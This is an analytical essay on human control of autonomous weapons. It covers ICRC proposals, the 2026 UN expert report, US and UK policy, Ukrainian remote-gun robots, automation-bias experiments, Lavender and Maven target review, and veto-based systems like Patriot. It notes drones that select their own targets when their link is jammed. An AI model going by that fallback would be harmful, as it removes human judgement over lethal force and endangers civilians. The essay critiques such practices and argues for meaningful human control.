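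The ICRC also fears that these weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Policing has stricter rules than battle. Human Rights Watch explains that, under human rights law, police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. A robot road guard would have to meet that standard if an army later used it to enforce a curfew.

The ICRC's other proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For autonomous weapons that neither ban covers, it wants users to supervise them, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and keep them away from civilians.

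Under these rules, states would prohibit a road guard that fires at people by itself. A version that fires only at armoured vehicles could be lawful, but because farmers use the road, the army would have to close the road whenever the gun was active. Attackers on foot could then walk past unless a soldier fired at them. A commander could fairly object that this leaves the camp exposed to the attackers it is most likely to meet, but the ICRC's ban would still allow a soldier to fire the gun at them by remote control.

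The working paper responded to a draft that the chair of the UN expert group had circulated in July. The ICRC proposed adding the ban on targeting people and a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It wrote that the lack of these provisions significantly undermined the text, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. These statements are compatible if the ICRC wanted to start negotiations first and strengthen the text later.

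### What states accepted in September 2026

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus. Their expert group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), another analysis by Sari, quotes the characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December 2025 draft required the combination to be "functionally integrated", but the final version only requires the parts to be "operating together".

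The chair thought the new wording left the meaning unchanged. Sari doubts this because, in a military network, one sensor may find a candidate target, another component may confirm it, and whichever weapon is available may fire. Read literally, the new wording could make a camera or an analysis program part of a weapon because it can contribute to an attack. What an engineer thinks is a traffic camera for the camp might then need a weapons review.

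According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system chooses does not count. An officer who designates three armoured cars that a patrol has just reported has selected a specific group, but if the officer permits attacks on any armoured car, the robot selects the targets and remains an autonomous weapon.

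Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists several human control measures in the draft that states were then discussing: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, place and number of attacks, assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and a means of deactivating the weapon. The chair's later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, confirms that the adopted report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not take this requirement to mean constant, direct human control at every phase.

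After the session, Human Rights Watch listed the wording it said states had removed. Some of that wording entered the text only in 2026, which complicates comparison with the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development are gone |
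| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations in the chain of command | Human Rights Watch reports that this reference is gone |
| Predictability and reliability | No such terms, but users must be able to anticipate and control the effects | The July draft added both, with traceability and explainability; Human Rights Watch reports that all four are gone |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair deleted the paragraph |
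| Types of target | States should restrict use to "military objects" | The ICRC objected that the July draft no longer had a restriction to military objectives by nature |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; international law "applicable in armed conflict", in the chair's summary |

Other evidence supports much of this account. In the transcript for 3 September, the United Nations chair explained that he had dropped the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards on reliability that same day, so if the final report has none, they were removed in the last two days. Austria later complained that important text had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last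 minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

On 2 September, the British delegate objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, though Britain was willing to keep explainability and suggested requiring systems to be "sufficiently" predictable. Australia also wanted a qualifier, such as "adequately". The lack of a distinct legal meaning is a good reason to define the terms but a weaker reason to delete them, since engineers can measure some of what they describe, such as how often a robot misidentifies a tractor.

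The deletions leave engineers' codes to cover more of the design stage. An engineer who wants to delay a robot because nobody has measured its errors at dusk may find little support in the UN report but can appeal to the ACM code's rules on evaluating risks. The UN report may still help indirectly, because the chair's summary mentions a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander cannot understand effects that nobody has tested.

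However, engineering codes cannot fill the whole gap. They bind only members of professional societies, and a government can usually find an engineer who does not belong to one. They also cannot replace the lost reference to ethical considerations, which concerned the chain of command. An engineer can document what the road guard does to farmers, but no engineering code obliges the officer to consider the farmers before switching it on.

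### Two more years of talks

The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 gave the expert group until 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The states have therefore not yet agreed that the rules will be binding.

*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing, and that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving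 faster than diplomacy.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In September, Russia said that existing law already applies fully, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Reuters reported that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. Türkiye accepted the September report but also rejected using the group's work as a step towards a treaty.

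Russia is right that existing law applies, and the ICRC bases much of its own argument on that law. They disagree about whether general rules are specific enough when the person applying them will not know what the weapon will hit. National guidelines can be specific, but a state can change them alone, and its enemies have no say in them. A treaty without the main military powers would mostly restrain the states least likely to build these weapons. The consensus rule gives those powers a reason to stay in the talks, but it also lets any one of them block the result. The ICRC said that 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution in October calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

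### American and British policy

The best-known national guideline is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can meet the standard by judging when, where and how to use a weapon that then selects targets by itself, so the directive does not require a human in the loop.

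The directive does require senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the department can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that fire at objects to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks. That exemption does not cover supervised weapons that select people as targets, so a robot guarding a road that fires at people by itself would need the review.

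Semi-autonomous weapons face fewer obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that they attack only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. The UN chair drew a similar line, so an American officer and a UN delegate could largely agree on which version of the road guard is autonomous, though they might still disagree about what to allow.

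The 2023 text of the directive, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments by the analyst Paul Scharre, covers design, development, acquisition and testing as well as use. It may therefore give American engineers more guidance on design than the UN report does. But the directive is departmental policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress.

British policy uses similarly flexible language. In 2022, the Ministry of Defence called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase leaves open whether a person has to select each target, the central issue in the British debate. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. At the UN in September 2026, the British delegate said measures of control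 may operate at different points in the chain of command. On that view, an officer who sets a robot's limits at midnight could count as the human involvement, even if nobody chooses the vehicle it destroys at 3 a.m.

### Three humanitarian questions

The law and the arguments about it support three questions to put to every alternative, alongside the four from engineers' codes.

It must be possible to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Before activation, someone must be able to state, with evidence, what the weapon might hit, where and for how long. A remote operator has to foresee the effects of one shot, but an officer who activates an autonomous gun for four hours has to foresee the effects of every shot it could fire, including any fired after refugees start using a nearby road at 2 a.m.

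One test is whether an identifiable person makes the legal judgement and answers for it. That person needs information about the target and its surroundings, time to think, and the power to refuse, so an army cannot meet the test just by naming an officer afterwards. A private who gets two seconds and a blurred image may be easy to identify, but holding him responsible would be unfair because the designers and commanders gave him no real chance to decide.

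One test is whether a weapon avoids selecting people as targets by sensor alone. This test is stricter than the law that states have so far accepted, so a weapon that fails it is not necessarily illegal. A gun that fires by itself at human shapes fails. A gun that fires only at armoured vehicles passes the ICRC's version of the test, but not a version that considers the dignity of the crew inside. If a robot picks out a person and a soldier approves the shot, the result depends on whether the soldier examines that person or simply accepts the robot's choice.

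## Is it enough that a person operates the robot or approves each attack?

Remote operators and approvers both make the final decision on every attack, but a remote operator identifies the target, while an approver checks the robot's label, such as "armoured car, 94%". Checking a label can be harder than identifying a target, because most labels will be right and, when one is wrong, the approver may see only the image the software misclassified.

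Liu and Xu (2025) stress in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful human control also requires the system to carry out what the person decides. To meet this standard with a weapon, the person needs a working link to it, a clear picture of the situation, enough time to decide, independent evidence and the freedom to refuse an attack.

Remote operation depends most on the connection, because nobody can steer or aim without live video. An approver could manage with a worse connection, since the robot only has to send a still picture and receive a yes or no. But a still picture doesn't show movement, such as a man limping forward with his hands up. Approval depends more on independent evidence. If the software has mistaken a tractor for an armoured car in a blurred image, the same image won't help the soldier much, but a second camera, a call to the patrol or a list of ambulances due that night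 might help.

The soldier has little time to decide, whether operating the robot or approving each attack. The robot's sensors detect a vehicle half a kilometre away, and a vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers that distance in 36 seconds. The software, the radio link and the gun each take some of that time, so the soldier has less than 36 seconds to think.

A soldier can refuse an attack by doing nothing, whether operating the robot or approving its attacks, but the social pressure differs. An approver who refuses rejects the recommendation of a machine that the army has bought and certified, and will have to explain the refusal if the vehicle it targeted turns out to be full of attackers.

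The two forms can also merge. If engineers add software that draws boxes around suspicious objects on the remote operator's video, the operator may gradually stop searching and check only the objects the software has marked. The gun and trigger haven't changed, but the operator's job is now much closer to approving attacks.

### A robot at a Ukrainian crossroads

The best-known example of remote operation on the ground comes from Ukraine's Third Army Corps. According to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a single Droid TW 12.7, a small vehicle with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days with its operator about 10 kilometres away. Drones overhead watched for movement, and once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired. The corps says the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough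 and no Ukrainian died.

These claims come from the unit itself. An early report, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, took them from an interview the commander gave to the robot's manufacturer. Accounts also differ on the date of the operation, which Washington Technology puts in the summer of 2025 and Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, puts late that year.

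The claim that the robot "held for 45 days" also needs qualifying. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that the robot worked in several positions and left every two days so that a team more than two miles behind the front could service and reload it. LBC also says the Russians were attacking in weather that hid them from ordinary drones, whereas the corps says its drones watched continuously. Both could be true at different times, but the difference matters because the operator relied on those drones to know whom to shoot. The commander says the Russians never realised a robot was firing at them and never hit it. If so, the case provides little evidence of how such a robot fares once the enemy is looking for it.

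None of these accounts reports how many people the robot shot, or whether any of them were civilians, wounded or trying to surrender. The operation therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the operator could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, though it is reasonable evidence that a remote gun can replace sentries in a dangerous place.

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a later attack that raises the same problem more sharply. Operators with three aerial drones and two ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad hiding in buildings near Dobropillya. The Russians never heard the robots. This was not in itself a violation, because the law does not require attackers to give the enemy a chance to surrender before opening fire. But if one of the five had tried to surrender, his life would have depended on whether an operator noticed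 it on a screen.

In November 2026, Ukraine sent 28 remotely operated armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

A remote gun also needs several people to run it, even though none of them is beside it. The robot at the crossroads had an operator, drone crews and a service team. Officers told Washington Technology that batteries and ammunition always run short. They also said that driving a ground robot is much harder than flying a drone because there are many more obstacles, so an army cannot simply hand the controls to its drone pilots.

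Even so, Ukrainian officers say they want a soldier to control everything these robots do. The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that she thinks it would be very dangerous to let the machines decide whom to kill, because civilians, including children and old people, still live where the robots fight. The farmers on the camp's road would face the same danger.

### Cutting the link and hunting the operator

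An enemy can defeat a remotely operated robot without touching it, by jamming its radio or by killing the person at the other end.

Kirichenko reports that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Some drones now avoid radio by trailing a fibre-optic cable. A ground robot could use a cable too, although a passing vehicle or a shell might cut it. If the robot is a gun that stays beside a camp, the army can bury the cable to protect it. The argument that jamming forces an army to choose between autonomy and returning a human sentry to the post is therefore much weaker for a fixed guard than for a robot that advances into enemy territory.

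Attacks on operators are harder to solve. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews well behind the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. The article does not name the brigades, and the 70% figure is from one brigade's worst week. Still, the reported losses show that remote operation can move the danger from the sentry to the operator.

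Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants drones that need no operators. Controlling drones from farther away would meet much of Strawser's concern about unnecessary risk while leaving a person in charge of each shot. However, the enemy can break a longer link in more places, and a delay of even half a second makes it harder to aim at a moving vehicle. An army that wants to protect its operators should still try moving them farther away before it turns to autonomy, because the added distance does not put anyone else at greater risk.

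Designers also have to decide what the robot does when the link fails. It can hold its fire and wait, drive back the way it came, or pick a target by itself, as ten Ukrainian drones did in 2026, according to a developer cited in Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A gun built to pick its own targets when the link fails is an autonomous weapon, even if a person normally controls it, and an enemy can trigger that behavior by jamming the link. Holding fire is safer for the farmers but leaves the camp undefended, so the army still needs soldiers nearby who can respond.

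### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The main worry about approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. Most research on it covers fields such as aviation and medicine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

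Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which some features were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser had finished its training and whether the advice was right.

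People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. More skilled participants switched less often. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

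The main results are better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who is wrong to defer, so these figures are not error rates. Switching is sensible when the advice is right, and a participant who had failed every practice round had good reason to take advice from any source.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring wrongful deference in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

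Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for skill and background, they predicted rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. If approvers at the road behaved like the cadets, they would switch from a correct judgement to the robot's wrong one about once for every twelve mistakes it made.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than blind trust. This figure is doubtful. It is supposed to cover only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly all the advice the cadets received. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so they would have received it about 524 times in total, and the analysis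 has 516 rounds. Many cadets who "rejected" correct advice may therefore have had the right answer already.

The comparison between cadets and the public has weaknesses too. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The statistical adjustment helps, but it cannot show that military training caused the difference, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim that it does.

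A bigger problem in applying either experiment to weapons is that participants looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received any advice. A soldier who approves a robot's proposals normally sees the robot's label first, and may never form a separate opinion. The participants also weren't exhausted, afraid or responsible for a death. The true rate of wrongful approval at the road could well be higher than 8%.

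A 2016 research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking. Better software can therefore make the approver worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a robot mislabels 10% of vehicles and a watchful soldier catches eight in ten of the mistakes, leaving 2% of vehicles mislabeled. An improved robot mislabels only 1%, but the soldier has relaxed and catches two in ten, leaving 0.8%. The improved robot is still safer in this hypothetical case, but nearly all of the safety now comes from the software, so the army would be wrong to describe the soldier as the safeguard.

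### What the Lavender sources described

The most serious allegations about human approval of attacks in a real war concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants but did not fire weapons itself. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans for assassination. According to The Conversation, the investigation relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence.

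The sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check the raw intelligence or why the machine had chosen someone. One source told Abraham, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

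The army rejects this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the army has the records and the sources are anonymous.

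If the sources are right, what the reviewer checks is as troubling as how long the check takes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports an alleged error rate of 10%, with examples such as a man with the same name as a Hamas member or someone who had inherited a militant's phone number. Checking that the target is male would not catch either error, however long the reviewer spent on it.

Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation. The term describes a person who trusts a machine too much, but these officers may have been following a policy that told them not to look further. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that excessive trust can come from procedures set by senior commanders. In that case, training individual officers to be more sceptical would do little good, because the people who wrote the policy would need to change their minds.

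### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raised similar questions on a larger scale. US Central Command said its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House put the total at more than 13,000 in 38 days.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program that Palantir built to combine satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, software finds possible targets in the video and puts yellow boxes around them. A user can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles available to attack it, and order the strike on the same screen. Human analysts are responsible for checking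 the labels.

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But according to Bloomberg, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. CSIS and Cooper may be comparing different things, but Cooper's statement suggests that armed forces could strike hundreds of targets a day before Maven if they had enough staff and had prepared their lists in advance.

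Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A spokesman said that AI screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. But the public does not know how many of the first day's targets the software proposed and how many planners had chosen months earlier. Nor does it know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took, what evidence they saw, or how often they said no. If reviewers approved all 1,000 proposals they saw, one would worry about rubber-stamping, but much less so if they approved 1,000 and rejected 3,000.

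CSIS writes that the software can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. This may be true, but the article gives no error rates to support it, and some of its information comes from Palantir's own documents.

On the first day of the war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that it is unclear whether AI played a part. A preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps had not been updated to show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Either way, a reviewer who checked the target only against the outdated maps would have approved it. A recent photograph or a local source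 might have revealed the mistake.

### How many reviewers does approval take?

Suppose an army receives 1,000 proposed attacks a day and wants a person to consider each one properly. Half an hour seems modest for checking the source, looking at recent images, finding out who else is nearby and weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. At that rate, the reviews take 500 hours of work a day.

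| Time per proposal | Total work per day | Reviewers at work at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Under 6 hours | Less than one |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 3 to 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | About 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | About 83 |

If checking each target takes half an hour, 21 people have to be at work around the clock. That requires about 63 people in eight-hour shifts, before allowing for illness, meals or days off. If the army wants two people to agree on each target, it needs twice as many. At 20 seconds per target, one person could check a whole day's targets in under six hours.

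Sixty-three reviewers are not many for a large army, but armed forces buy this software partly to employ fewer people. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If those 20 people worked 12-hour days and did nothing except review 1,000 proposals a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each. There is no evidence that so small a team handled the strikes on Iran, but the calculation shows how cutting staff can reduce the time reviewers have to think.

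Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Spending half an hour considering an attack on each would require about 36 people on duty at all times. Commanders do not have to consider attacking every object the software finds, so the actual workload is smaller, but someone still has to decide which objects to leave out.

The average workload also understates demand in the busiest hours. Twenty-one reviewers can deal with 42 proposals an hour. If 200 arrive together during an enemy assault, the last one waits nearly five hours. By then the armoured car has gone, and a school bus may be parked in its place. Commanders will be tempted to shorten the reviews. They could instead keep extra reviewers in reserve or let some targets go.

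A single robot guarding a road may produce only three proposals in a night, so one soldier can review them all, but the soldier has perhaps 20 seconds for each. More reviewers would not add time, so the army has to create it in other ways, for example with a barrier that makes drivers stop, a warning light, or a sensor two kilometres up the road, which gives the soldier more than two minutes if the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h. Approval therefore depends on staffing and the time available as well as on design, and an engineer who designs only the approval button leaves most of the problem unsolved.

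### Designs that make approval real

The simplest improvement, which follows from how the two experiments worked, is for the soldier to record what the picture shows before seeing the robot's label. If the soldier's record and the label disagree, the gun stays locked until a second person has looked. This order probably helps, but neither experiment compared it with showing the label first. It also takes several more seconds, which a reviewer of planned air strikes can spare more easily than a soldier at the road.

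Designers can also have the screen show evidence against the robot's proposal. Instead of "armoured car, 94%", it might show that the heat pattern also fits a tractor and that the clinic expects an ambulance at about this time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much effort, can make misplaced trust more likely. A bare percentage is too simple because it makes the soldier feel certain without providing anything to check.

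Telling users how well a tool has been tested helps, at least if they are trained. The West Point cadets followed an adviser described as extensively tested nearly twice as often as one described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference among the public. A warning such as "unreliable at dusk" may therefore help a trained soldier but have little effect on an untrained one.

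Another method is to insert known errors. Airport security uses similar software, which adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether the screener notices. An army could mix 20 false proposals into every 1,000, such as a tractor labelled as an armoured car. A reviewer who approves 15 of the 20 needs rest, more training or a different job. The false proposals also make errors more common, which may counteract the complacency that very accurate software produces. The system must make it impossible for an approved test to fire a real weapon. At the road, a soldier who suspects a test may hesitate during a real attack, so the method suits planned strikes better.

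Limiting how many attacks the software proposes gives the reviewer time to consider each one. The software could send each person no more than two proposals an hour and hold the rest until someone is free. The limit has to be difficult to remove, because a commander will most want to remove it on the busiest day, when mistakes are also most likely. The army will miss some legitimate targets as a result, and if it is unwilling to accept that, it should not claim that a person considers every attack.

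Logging requires the reviewing soldier to record, before approving an attack, which piece of evidence other than the robot's label supports it. Investigators can later see what the soldier knew, and supervisors can notice if a reviewer has approved 400 proposals in a row. But reviewers may start pasting the same sentence into every entry, so someone has to read the logs. A supervisor who used the logs to punish refusals would take away the freedom to refuse that they are meant to protect.

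Neither experiment tested inserted errors, rate caps or logs, and Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which methods against automation bias work best. An army could run a trial without much difficulty. It could give two groups of tired soldiers the same 500 proposals, including 50 planted mistakes, at the pace it expects in war, and let only one group use the new design. If both groups approve 30 of the mistakes, the design did not help soldiers catch them.

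### Answers to the code and humanitarian questions

Both forms can meet the engineers' questions and the humanitarian ones, but under different conditions.

| Question | Remote operation | Approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm justified and minimised? | Better than autonomy where a clear picture lets the operator avoid mistakes | Only if reviewers actually remove the software's mistakes |
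| Have designers tested and disclosed the limits? | Tests must cover jamming, delay and poor video | Tests must cover tired reviewers at wartime pace |
| Do foreign civilians count fully? | Yes, if the gun holds its fire when the picture or link fails | Yes, if reviewers have the time and evidence to notice civilians |
| Can engineers object and be heard? | Depends on the organisation | Depends on the organisation, and engineers also need to know the staffing plan |
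| Can someone foresee and limit the effects? | Yes, shot by shot | Yes, if approval covers a stated target and number of shots |
| Does an identifiable person judge and answer for it? | Usually the operator | The reviewer, or the commander who made proper review impossible |
| Does it avoid selecting people by sensor alone? | Yes | Only if the reviewer examines the person |

Remote operation makes it fairly clear who is responsible, because the person who fires has normally also looked for the target. Responsibility was less clear at the Ukrainian crossroads, where drones detected the movement and the operator received a signal once someone had confirmed the threat. An operator who cannot see the target well relies on a colleague's judgement, as artillery crews have long done. At least two people can then answer for the shot, but the army should record who confirmed what.

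Remote operation makes each shot more careful, but it does not address the worry Olsthoorn reports, that commanders may decide to attack more readily when they risk no soldiers.

Whether a person's approval of each attack is enough depends on conditions that the reviewer does not control. The army should hold the commander responsible for the pace of decisions and the designers responsible for the screen, rather than blame a rushed private, and it should name those responsible before the weapon goes into use.

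Each burst of fire also needs its own approval. If a soldier approves an attack on an armoured car and the robot keeps shooting until its sensors register no movement, it may fire at a crew member climbing out with his hands raised. The gun should lock after each burst so that the soldier looks again before approving another.

Engineers can do more than provide an approval button. ACM's code requires them to evaluate a system's risks, and a system that needs 21 alert reviewers is risky if the customer plans to provide three. An engineer can specify the number of reviewers, test the design with that many people, and refuse to describe it as human-controlled with fewer. If the manager deletes the number from the specification, the engineer can report a specific danger, which is much more likely to be taken seriously than a general unease about killer robots.

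## Can a person supervise a weapon that fires by itself?

A fast missile leaves a person very little time to approve each attack. A weapon with a human on the loop avoids the wait for approval by attacking unless a person vetoes it.

Under either default, the soldier at the camp's road could watch the same screen and have the same ten seconds to press a button. The defaults differ in what the gun does when nobody presses it. Suppose the robot labels 100 vehicles hostile, of which 90 carry attackers and 10 carry farmers. The soldier judges every vehicle correctly when paying attention, but is distracted and presses nothing a fifth of the time. If the gun needs approval to fire, it fails to fire at 18 of the attackers' vehicles and hits no farmers. If it fires unless the soldier vetoes it, it hits all the attackers' vehicles and two of the farmers'.

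Losing the radio link has the same effect as a long lapse in the supervisor's attention. A gun that fires only with approval stops, but one that fires unless vetoed keeps shooting at whatever its software labels hostile. Engineers can prevent this by letting the gun fire only while it receives a steady signal from the supervisor's console, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a pedal. But then an enemy can stop the gun by jamming the signal, and resistance to jamming is one of the reasons for making weapons autonomous.

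The better default depends partly on which mistake would lead to more deaths. Let *p* be the chance that a target is really hostile, *M* the number of people who die if the weapon spares a real attacker, and *W* the number who die if it fires at the wrong target. When nobody responds, firing leads to fewer deaths on average if *p* is greater than *W* / (*M* + *W*).

If a missile could kill 200 sailors on a ship, and the most likely mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard, the threshold is 2/202, or about 1%. If an attacker on a road could kill two soldiers, and the most likely mistake is hitting a farm truck carrying three people, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%. The formula is crude because it gives sailors' and farmers' lives equal weight and ignores the law, which requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever the odds. Still, it explains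 why letting a weapon fire unless a person vetoes it can be reasonable on a ship but reckless on the road.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised mode of this kind. One of the oldest is the U.S. Navy's Phalanx gun. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* dates its sea trials to 1977 and its production to 1978. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only close-in weapon in service that can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target and assess the result.

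Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and longer-range missiles, and its crew can switch it to the Auto-Special mode described earlier. Patriot does similar work on land. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that all three can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the engagement before the system fires. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space.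 Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much easier to make.

The case for a veto depends on how many seconds a person has to use it. In an illustrative case, a ship detects a missile 25 km away and has to hit it while it is still at least 5 km away. The software needs 8 seconds to classify the missile, and the interceptor needs 7 seconds to reach it.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
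|---|---|---|
| Time to cover the full 25 km | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Time left for a person to decide | 52 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Time left per missile if four arrive together | 13 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

A person might have time to approve an attack on the slower missile, but hardly on four of the faster ones. The veto leaves the ship with a defence when time runs out, though it gives the supervisor no more time before launch. If the interceptor can be aborted, its 7 seconds of flight give the supervisor extra time to stop a mistake.

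Failing to fire can be deadly. An Iranian drone that got past American defences in Kuwait killed six US soldiers, according to Euronews' *Iranian drone that killed US soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defences* (2026). A missile or drone has nobody aboard who could surrender, and destroying it usually kills no one. Hawley, who is otherwise pessimistic about supervision, accepts near-autonomous operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He adds that operators can also lose such a battle by distrusting the automation and intervening too much.

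### The Patriot errors of 2003

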